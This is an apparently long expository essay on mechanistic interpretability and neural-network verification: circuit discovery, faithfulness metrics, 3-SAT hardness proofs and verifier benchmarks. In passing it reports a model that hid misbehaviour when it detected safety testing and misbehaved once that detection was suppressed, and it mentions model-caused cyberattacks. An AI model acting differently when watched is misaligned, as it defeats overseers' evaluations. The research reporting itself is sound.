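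They tested the models on 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Replacing everything outside a circuit with average values preserved performance on the task, while removing the circuit severely damaged performance.

One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and nine edges:

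1. One neuron becomes active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's output, which determines the closing mark.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 edges in the whole model, including the nine in this circuit. An analyst could plausibly examine all 41 without knowing the task in advance.

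Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, and when they tried longer lists on the full model, it did fail to close them correctly. An unrelated opening bracket in an earlier comment made the model use two closing brackets where one was needed. Reading the circuit showed which untested inputs would fail, as static analysis of a program can.

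Each of these circuits still took a researcher about a day of work, for tasks that seemed simple. For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but increases the loss, so the more readable model is less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems.

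Training a new, readable model also doesn't explain an existing one. Gao and colleagues describe early experiments that train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with extra layers translating between their activations. According to Turner and colleagues, Drori repeated the work on sparse models and found that small, readable circuits can misrepresent what even the sparse model computes.

### Whether to aim for the whole model

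Two of the laboratories that did much of this research have since changed their priorities. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering and would work on specific safety problems instead. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues give several reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Features extracted by a second network still leave a substantial error that shows no sign of going away. Models compensate when researchers remove a component, which confuses the results. Many important behaviours now involve long chains of reasoning and the use of outside tools. The team also saw no evidence that readable models would become cheap enough to replace the leading ones.

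Nanda and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in a set of safety tests, partly because it often detected that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this detection from the model's activations, it misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases. They found the direction by comparing one pair of contrasting prompts. The example shows that partial understanding can be useful, but it doesn't show that complete understanding is impossible. Nanda and colleagues accept this and call ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several". They want researchers to judge it by whether it helps with practical tasks, not by how closely it approximates a model.

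In December 2026, Lindsey explained a similar shift at Anthropic towards work likely to help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models can increasingly solve tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they do write may catch fewer problems. Another is that the company needs to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real people and systems, and these investigations often depend on knowing what the model was representing internally when it acted.

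In the Alignment Forum comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader worried that the shift might rule out important discoveries, which rarely have a predictable use. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have justified their work by its results within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from smaller steps. They disagree largely about how science advances, and experiments on transformers won't settle that.

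The disagreement about how readable networks are is easier to test. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90 percent had one main role, while only 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. The figures depend on what counts as one role and on how many weak activations the check includes. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive paid particular attention to Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring or working with Goodfire, his employer.

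Even if he is right about neurons, their connections could still be hard to read. The harmful weight that Turner and colleagues found, from "IN" to "utions", connects two tokens whose meanings were already clear. Neurons in large models are connected through a stream with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, so we should expect interference between them too.

A network can also be simple on each input but complicated overall. Bushnaq and colleagues' model needed 205 parts on an average token but about 10,000 across all its text. Tigges and colleagues could remove most neuron activations on any one run, but different runs kept different neurons. These results are encouraging for explaining particular answers, but an account of the whole model has to include every part that matters on any input.

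*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also raises an objection about the inputs. It praises the work on neurons but points out that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had seen. Explanations that work on ordinary text don't necessarily extend to such situations.

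## Why a network with no loops or branches is still hard to analyse

To predict how a system behaves on untested inputs, an analyst needs conclusions that hold for every input. Loops are a major reason this is difficult for programs, because the analyst may not know how many times a loop will run or whether it will stop. To reason about all its passes at once, the analyst has to find a loop invariant, a statement that stays true after every pass, such as "`i` never exceeds the length of the array".

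A standard transformer's forward pass, the calculation that turns a piece of text into scores for the next token, goes through a fixed number of layers in a fixed order and always ends. The analyst therefore needs no loop invariants or widening. For the same reason, an algorithm can always answer some questions about a ReLU network that no algorithm can answer for all programs, but the search may take far too long.

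### On-off patterns

A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Once an analyst knows which units are on, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. The threshold network, d = ReLU(b − 10) − ReLU(b − 11), has two units and so four conceivable patterns:

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs with this pattern | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | b up to 10 | 0 |
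| on | off | b above 10 and up to 11 | b − 10 |
| on | on | b above 11 | 1 |
| off | on | none | none |

The last pattern can't occur because no number is both at most 10 and above 11. Inputs that share a pattern form an activation region, which resembles the set of inputs that satisfy a path condition in a program.

A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, though the true number is often smaller. If all n units are in one layer and take the same single number as input, each switches at one point, so there are at most n + 1 regions, each with one pattern. But if each unit takes a different input, all 2ⁿ patterns can occur.

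In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked 45 networks from a prototype system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns of active and inactive units. Their method considers a unit's two states separately only when it has to, and many units turned out not to matter, which made the search at least ten times smaller. They proved, for example, that the system always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away.

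### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

Katz and colleagues also showed why we shouldn't expect a method that is fast on every network. They showed that deciding whether any allowed input leads to an output that meets a given condition, such as being dangerous advice, is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and such a method would also quickly solve a large family of other hard problems.

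The proof starts from one of those problems, called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins three variables, or their negations, by "or". The task is to find out whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute each part:

- **Not:** 1 − x.
- **Or:** 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z), which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 otherwise.
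- **And:** the sum of the clauses' outputs, which equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true.

A network can represent the formula (x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z) by computing 1 for each true clause and 0 for each false one, then adding the results. If x is 1 and the others are 0, both clauses output 1 and the total is 2. If x and y are 1 and z is 0, the second clause outputs 0 and the total is 1. The network can output 2 exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast method for deciding whether a network can produce a given output would also be a fast method for 3-SAT.

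The network's inputs can also be fractions, so the proof has to force each one to be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues tried to do this by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to be between 0 and ε, for a very small ε. But at x = 0.5 the sum is 0, which meets the requirement. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired this and another gap in the proof. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) uses a simpler condition for inputs between 0 and 1:

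x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0

When x is at most 0.5, the ReLU outputs 0 and the left side equals x, so the only solution is x = 0. When x is above 0.5, the left side equals 1 − x, so the only solution is x = 1.

Sälzer and Lange showed that the on-off pattern is the only hard part to find. Given the pattern, an analyst can solve the rest with fast linear programming methods. The problem therefore stays manageable if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that analysing a network without nonlinear units requires only linear programming.

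Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so making a network shallow doesn't help. Reducing the number of inputs may not help either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes all of a formula's variables as the base-4 digits of a single number, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so that true, false, true becomes 0.131. The proof covers a version of the problem that allows only inputs made of these digits.

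### Bounds that widen with depth

Most verification tools try to avoid checking patterns one by one by calculating bounds on the output, much as abstract interpretation does for a program. The method that needs the least computation passes an interval through each layer. If `b` is between 0 and 20 in the threshold network, the first unit is between 0 and 10 and the second is between 0 and 9. Subtracting them gives a range of −9 to 10 for `d`, although the true range is 0 to 1. The range is too wide because the method treats the two units as independent, but the first can only reach 10 when the second is at 9. On the branching program, intervals gave the exact range because each branch sets `d` to a constant.

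A method called CROWN keeps track of how the units depend on the same input. It places each ReLU between two straight lines and writes the limits on the output as linear functions of the original input. In the example, the first unit is at most 0.5b, and the second is at least 0.5(b − 11). This gives:

d ≤ 0.5b − 0.5(b − 11) = 5.5

A similar calculation gives a lower limit of −4.5. A tool can tighten these limits by splitting the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. If `b` is at most 10, both units are off and `d` is 0. If `b` is between 10 and 20, the first unit is exactly b − 10 and the second is at least b − 11, so `d` is at most 1.

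| Method | Range for d when b is between 0 and 20 |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −9 to 10 |
| Linear bounds with the best slopes | −4.5 to 5.5 |
| Linear bounds after one split | 0 to 1 |

One split was enough here, but a large network may need an enormous number of them, which is how the 2ⁿ patterns return.

Errors also build up from layer to layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next adds these to get twice the first input. The true range is −2 to 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4. If a network repeated these steps for 12 layers, the interval would be 64 times too wide.

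To save memory in their experiments, they divided networks between two graphics processors and used intervals for some of the intermediate bounds. Compared with ordinary CROWN, the final bounds barely changed for a network with two layers, but they changed by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up to 792 with six. The bounds were still correct, but bounds that wide are unlikely to prove anything useful.

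Bounds can lose precision at more points in a transformer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends bounds to models on the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2. Its method handles matrix multiplications exactly, as well as the products of queries and keys if no normalisation comes before them. GPT-2 normalises the residual stream first, so even its attention scores need an extra error term. Softmax, normalisation and the activation functions introduce further error.

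### What verification tools can handle

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part that year. The July 2026 results cover 13 tools, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best ones still combine linear bounds with branch and bound. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 cases in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came close behind. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they had AI write the code.

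Most of the tests check local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. The largest network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of its tests change a single pixel and others change the whole image, so the difficulty depends on how much the input may vary as well as on the network's size.

The competition's transformers are much smaller than GPT-2 small. The two models in its transformer benchmark classify images and have two or three layers, each with three heads. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation with a simpler form of normalisation. A benchmark about chatbot safety uses a language model to turn sentences into lists of numbers, but the tools verify only a small classifier, with 128 hidden units, that takes those lists as input.

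A verifier can leave cases unresolved even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Kaulen trained six such image classifiers and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It left 4.99 percent of the 60,000 cases unresolved overall, and 14.33 percent of the 10,000 cases for the hardest network.

Verification tools can have bugs. One benchmark tests for these with 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas, half of which have a solution, so the organisers know the right answers in advance. Across the main track, the winner had one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the fourth-placed tool had 94.

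A proof of robustness would be useful in dependency tracing because it can show that the answer doesn't depend on where an input lies within a given range. The proof doesn't identify the components that produce the answer.

### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard it is to find circuits in MLPs. One problem is to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that, with every other neuron removed, produces the same output as the full network. For a single input, this is NP-complete. The problem is still hard if the number of layers is limited, or if the circuit can exceed the smallest one by a fixed number of neurons.

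The problem is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. An analyst can check a proposed circuit on a single input by running it once, but checking it on all inputs means searching for one where it differs from the network, which is itself hard. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this difference in difficulty helps explain why circuits that look right on a set of test inputs can fail on others.

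They also found easier questions that are still useful. One is how to find a circuit that reproduces the output and identify at least one neuron that the circuit can't do without. This can be done by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. The remaining circuit still reproduces the output, and the restored neuron is essential to it. This takes at most one run per neuron, but the circuit may contain many neurons it doesn't need.

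Adolfi and colleagues place ACDC, the automated search that removes edges one at a time, in this easier category. ACDC probably doesn't solve the hard problem, because it runs too quickly. They think it succeeds by finding circuits that are only partly minimal.

An analyst can also test whether the output would survive the removal of any few neurons from a small set by trying every combination. For 20 neurons and one input, this takes at most about a million runs. The test would reveal backups like those in the indirect-object circuit, provided they are in the set.

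These theorems describe the worst case. The proofs use specially built networks, and a trained network might have a structure that makes its circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the evidence is against it, partly because existing search methods often disagree. This disagreement is fairly weak evidence, since the methods can also disagree for other reasons, such as using different values to replace the parts they remove. The theorems also concern circuits that reproduce the output exactly, while circuit researchers usually accept an approximate match, which Adolfi and colleagues leave to future work.

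### Twenty-three trillion paths

Counting the routes through a transformer shows another way in which fixed depth can be misleading. In each layer of GPT-2 small, information can pass through one of the 12 heads or skip them all and stay in the residual stream. This makes 13 options per layer, and over 12 layers:

13¹² ≈ 23 trillion paths

The count leaves out the MLPs. Information can pass through or skip the MLP in each of the 12 layers, so including them multiplies the total by 2¹², or 4,096. The count also leaves out the many token positions from which a head can read.

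A program can also have 13¹² paths, if it makes 12 jumps in a row, each through a table with 13 targets. But the processor follows only one path on each run, and a log of the 12 jump targets identifies it. The analyst can ignore the code on the other paths, though they still need to know why the program jumped to those targets.

A transformer adds up the contributions of all its paths on every run. Most may be tiny, but an analyst can't discard them just for being small. If each of the 23 trillion paths contributed a trillionth of a unit in the same direction, they would add up to 23 units. Large contributions can also cancel, as when one head erases what another wrote.

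Analysts can compute the total effect of all the paths without listing them. A gradient combines the effects along every path in one backward pass, and a single matrix calculation adds up the scaled edges of an attribution graph. The hard part is explaining the total in terms a person can follow, which usually means finding a few paths that account for most of it.

The program loses much of its advantage when the analyst wants a conclusion about every input, because the analyst must then consider every path that any input can take. This is why DART needed so many runs to find the four-message attack.

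### Why one layer of attention is not a lookup table

Even a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs can be harder to analyse than it looks. Elhage and colleagues described such models as collections of three-token patterns, in which an earlier token and the current token make a particular next token more or less likely. They argued that an analyst can read these patterns directly from the weights. If the patterns simply added up, the model would be a large lookup table.

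A small task shows that this isn't always so. Suppose the only texts are "A C = 1", "A D = 0", "B C = 0" and "B D = 1", and the model has to predict the last token. Knowing only one letter doesn't help, because each letter appears once with 1 and once with 0.

A table of three-token patterns would give each letter a fixed score, positive if it favours 1 and negative if it favours 0. The table would get all four texts right only if A + C and B + D were positive and A + D and B + C were negative. But each pair of sums adds up to A + B + C + D, which can't be both positive and negative. A fixed score for the "=" sign wouldn't change this, because it would add the same amount to both totals.

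Two attention heads can solve the task:

| Text so far | Head 1 reads | Head 1 favours | Head 2 reads | Head 2 favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A C = | C | 1 | A | nothing |
| A D = | D | 0 | A | nothing |
| B C = | B | nothing | C | 0 |
| B D = | B | nothing | D | 1 |

Head 1 has a very high attention score for B and a very low one for A. When B is present, it gets nearly all the attention, so the head copies almost nothing from C or D. Head 2 does the same with A and B swapped. Head 1's weights connecting C to the answer 1 are the same in every text, but they have an effect only when B is absent.

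An analyst can still describe the model as a set of three-token patterns that compete for attention, and can read the score for each pair of tokens from the weights. However, each pattern's effect depends on the other tokens in the text. For example, a head might make related nouns more likely in news articles, but in computer code attend strongly to keywords and write nothing, which a list of its noun patterns wouldn't show.

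### Generated text as a loop

A chatbot generates an answer in a loop of forward passes. In each pass, the model predicts a token, which is added to the text before the next pass. The loop usually runs until the model produces a token that marks the end, so the number of passes depends on what the model writes. Developers can guarantee that the loop stops by setting a maximum length, but it can still be long. In a 500-token answer from GPT-2 small, a chain of influence can pass through as many as 6,000 layers.

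Each choice of token is also a branch. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order, and every later pass then starts from a different text. An analysis based on bounds would have to follow both tokens whenever it couldn't determine which one the model would output, and the number of possible texts could soon become unmanageable.

*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the usual ways of representing sets of values in network verification were designed for a small, constant number of layers. The paper covers a different kind of loop, found in networks that repeat a calculation until the result settles. Its method needs a quick way to check whether one set of values lies inside another, because if it does, further passes will produce no new values. The same kind of check is used in program analysis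 to determine when to stop analysing a loop.

The loop in text generation is easier to follow in one respect, because everything that one pass contributes to the next is in the text. Models often store keys and values from earlier passes, but only to avoid recalculating them. An analyst can therefore keep the finished text fixed and trace any token separately, as attribution graphs do. To find out what would have followed a different token, the analyst has to change the token and let the model continue from there.

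## Checking that a slice or a circuit is right

A slice and a circuit are each meant to be a small part of a system that is enough to explain one of its outputs. An analyst can test this by running the part on its own, but a part that gives the right output may still be incomplete.

### Testing a slice

A slice for `out` in the nine-line program should give `out` the same value as the whole program, include every line that can affect `out`, and contain few other lines.

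The earlier dynamic slice for `b` = 5, with `i` and `j` different, contained only lines 3, 8 and 9. At `b` = 20 the slice gives 0 but the program gives 1, so an analyst who tested only small values of `b` would wrongly accept the slice.

To check for missing lines, researchers need a list of real dependences, often called the ground truth. They can get it from a trace, a log of the instructions in a run and the addresses they read and write. If line 7 writes to cell 0 and line 8 then reads cell 0, line 8 depends on line 7 in that run, so a static slice that omits line 7 is wrong.

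Traces can reveal a missed dependence, but they can't prove there are none unless they cover every possible input. For example, a thousand traces in which `i` and `j` differ wouldn't show that line 7 is irrelevant, because the next caller might pass equal positions. A log of reads and writes also misses implicit flows, so the analyst has to look for those by changing inputs and running the program again.

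Researchers who have the source code can also use the compiler's records. A compiler can record where each function starts, which source line an instruction came from and how many entries a jump table has. These records cover code that no test reaches, but they contain only what the compiler worked out. It can compile lines 7 and 8 without knowing whether `i` equals `j`, and an indirect call without listing the possible targets. To get that missing information, researchers usually fall back on traces.

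An ordinary transformer has no such records, because training produced its weights. Researchers can compare a circuit's behaviour with the full model's, or test their methods on artificial models with known circuits.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

When they published the indirect-object circuit, Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria that resemble the tests for a slice:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model.
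- **Completeness:** the circuit contains every component the model uses for the task.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains no components that are irrelevant to the task.

Researchers often measure faithfulness on a scale where 0 means no better than removing everything and 1 means the same as the full model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use this formula:

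faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is a score, such as how much higher the model rates "Mary" than "John". N is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit replaced, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. If the full model scores 4 and the fully replaced one scores −1, a circuit that scores 3 has a faithfulness of (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

Faithfulness can also be above 1. A circuit that leaves out the heads that lower the correct name's score might score 5, for a faithfulness of 1.2. Mueller and colleagues use two measures that treat this case differently, both averaged over circuits of ten sizes. The circuit performance ratio is the average faithfulness, so 1.2 counts as better than 1. The circuit-model distance is the average absolute difference between faithfulness and 1, so 1.2 counts as an error of 0.2, the same as 0.8.

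According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the ratio is more useful for finding what makes a model do well, while the distance is more useful for explaining its whole algorithm. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that the distance can penalise a method for correctly finding components that work against the answer. These components have large effects, so the method adds them to the circuit early, which lowers the circuit's faithfulness.

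A faithful circuit can be incomplete. In the OR gate described earlier, either of two heads is enough for an output of 1, so a circuit with only head A is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues test completeness by removing the same components from the circuit and the full model. If the circuit is complete, the two outputs stay close whichever components are removed. In the OR gate, when head A is removed, the model still outputs 1 because of head B, but the circuit outputs 0.

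Their minimality test also allows for backups. Removing a backup head alone changes little, so the head would look irrelevant. They therefore keep a component if removing it matters after they have removed some other set of components.

### What replaces the removed parts

All these scores depend on what researchers put in place of the parts they remove. Suppose a head outputs 7 when a sentence repeats a name and 5 when it doesn't, and a later component subtracts 5 from what it receives. On a sentence with a repeated name, the results are:

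| Replacement for the head's output | Value received | Result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 | |
| Zero | 0 | −5 | −7 |
| Average over equal numbers of both kinds of sentence | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Value from a sentence without repetition | 5 | 0 | −2 |

Only the last replacement removes exactly the repetition signal. Using zero also removes the constant 5 that the later component relies on, and using the average leaves half the signal in place. Wang and colleagues used an average, but only over sentences with three different names, which would give 5 here.

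Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven published studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They retested the indirect-object circuit, which had originally recovered 87 percent of the full model's preference for the right name. Scores were lower when they replaced values with those from another input instead of averages, and also when they replaced values at every token position. The original circuit describes connections at specific positions, but when they removed individual connections instead of whole heads, the median score was well over 100 percent.

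The score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100 percent if we average first. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real circuit. Scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. This is probably because the full model barely preferred either name on those few prompts, so the formula divided by a number close to zero.

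The choice of replacement value can determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a small transformer compiled from a program that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, so the correct circuit can leave the connection out. But setting the value to zero destroys the positions, so the correct circuit then has to include the connection.

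ACDC originally did poorly on compiled models when it replaced activations with values from other inputs, but perfectly when it replaced them with zeros, because the answer key listed the edges needed when the replacement is zero. When Miller and colleagues used a key that assumed the same replacement values as the search, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

They conclude that researchers have to decide what the task includes. Zeros are suitable if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, and averages are suitable if researchers take that decision as given and ask only how the model picks the right name.

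### Tests with a known answer

The correct circuit in a compiled transformer is reliably known, but the weights don't look like those of trained models. *InterpBench* (2024) tries to make the test more realistic by training transformers to follow the circuits of compiled ones. It contains 85 of these models, plus one trained on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Such models are hard to make. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 more programs, but 21 of the trained transformers didn't reproduce their program's behaviour and another program didn't compile in time, which left eight usable models.

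Mueller and colleagues combine both approaches by testing search methods on ordinary models and on one model with a known indirect-object circuit. For the known circuit, they report the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen real edge above a randomly chosen false one, where guessing gives about 0.5. For the ordinary models, the table shows the circuit-model distance on the indirect-object task, where 0 is best.

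| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP with another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG with another input | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Real patching did worse than random scores on the known circuit, although it should be the most accurate method because the gradient methods only estimate its results. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples because patching is slow, and that testing edges separately can't predict the effect of removing many at once.

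EAP did better on the known circuit when it replaced values with averages than when it replaced them with values from another input, but it did worse on the ordinary models. The measurements on ordinary models also used values from another input, which favours circuits found the same way. A good distance score is therefore partly a result of using the same procedure for the search and the test.

### Eighty-five circuits for one function

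A known answer is also less decisive if a network has several correct circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the function perfectly.

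The researchers then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, about 45,500 in total. The researchers also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps when changed. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

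As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so it may also be lower in models that have to do many things with limited space. Even so, none of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't show which explanation is right, because very different explanations can be almost the same size. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation may not need to be unique if it can be used to predict and control behaviour. That seems right for someone who only needs a working circuit. A program can have several correct slices too, as when either of two assignments is enough to keep a sum positive. But saying that a model "uses" a particular algorithm is a stronger claim, which a perfect faithfulness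 score doesn't support.

### The same circuit for different tasks

Most circuit papers study one task, so they can't show whether the circuit is specific to that task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five models and six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used EAP-IG to find the top 10 percent of components. They then built the task's circuit from the components that appeared in at least half of these lists. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as components, and once with single neurons.

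| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's list that the task's circuit covers | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs were consistent across examples but not specific to their tasks. For example, removing the addition circuit damaged other tasks about as much as removing those tasks' own circuits. Circuits made of neurons were task-specific, but few neurons recurred across examples. Li and Subramani got similar results when they replaced values with averages instead of zeros.

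In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, and 14 of those were whole MLPs. This makes the overlap less surprising, because an MLP does many jobs and removing one harms many tasks. The scoring method affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). For the same task, the overlap between EAP-IG's circuits and those from relevance patching, another scoring method, was only 0.23.

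*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reports more separation between circuits for arithmetic and grammar, which had limited overlap and did poorly on each other's tasks. This is compatible with Li and Subramani's result because they measured the damage from removing circuits, while this study measured how well circuits work alone. A shared MLP can be necessary for both addition and grammar without being enough for either.

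### One circuit with two mechanisms

A circuit also depends on the examples used to find it. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed two tasks and searched for one circuit on the mixture. The tasks were addition and entity binding, in which the model reads where several objects are and then has to name the one in a given box. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits with 5 percent of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

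| Examples used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scored at least as well on both tasks as the separate ones, so a researcher couldn't tell from its scores that it combines two mechanisms. But they could tell from its edges, of which 28 percent appeared in both separate circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit and 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit.

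A circuit found on some examples of a task may fail on others that look similar. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the indirect-object sentences, and tested each variant's circuit on related variants. In 43 of 136 pairs, both circuits worked on both variants. In 86 pairs only one did, and in seven pairs neither did. A circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by their edge scores and then finding a circuit for each group.

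### Different circuits with one mechanism

The opposite mistake is to assume that circuits with different edges implement different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the task the same, continuing a repeated sequence of words, and varied only how common the words were. The researchers used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran ACDC three times on each model for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits.

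In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.366 between two circuits from different bands and 0.385 between two from the same band, so the low overlap across bands is weak evidence that rare and common words use separate circuits. To test for specialisation, the team started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in just one band. This raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, so the extra edges were useful for words of any frequency. In all but the smallest model, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

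The team also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and the method correctly found two mechanisms.

A circuit can also get a misleadingly high score when researchers search for individual edges but test it with every outgoing edge of the selected components in place, as they often do. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 points.

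These results make Rai and colleagues' one-way failures harder to interpret. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from rarer words reached 92.1 percent accuracy on common words, while circuits from common words reached only 71.7 percent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the rare-word circuits had more edges. Size can't explain Rai and colleagues' failures, because they compared circuits of equal size, but a one-way failure could still mean that one circuit includes more of a shared mechanism. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms.

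### Circuits with a proof

All these tests use a finite set of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, February 2026) introduced searches that prove a circuit matches the full network on every input in a continuous region, made up of all small changes to a chosen set of images. Each search joins the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance. The search removes a part only if the verifier proves that the outputs always stay within that tolerance.

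They compared this with an ordinary search that tests only sampled images. Both searches set the removed parts to zero.

| Images | Ordinary circuits that hold across the region | Average size, ordinary | Average size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
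| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

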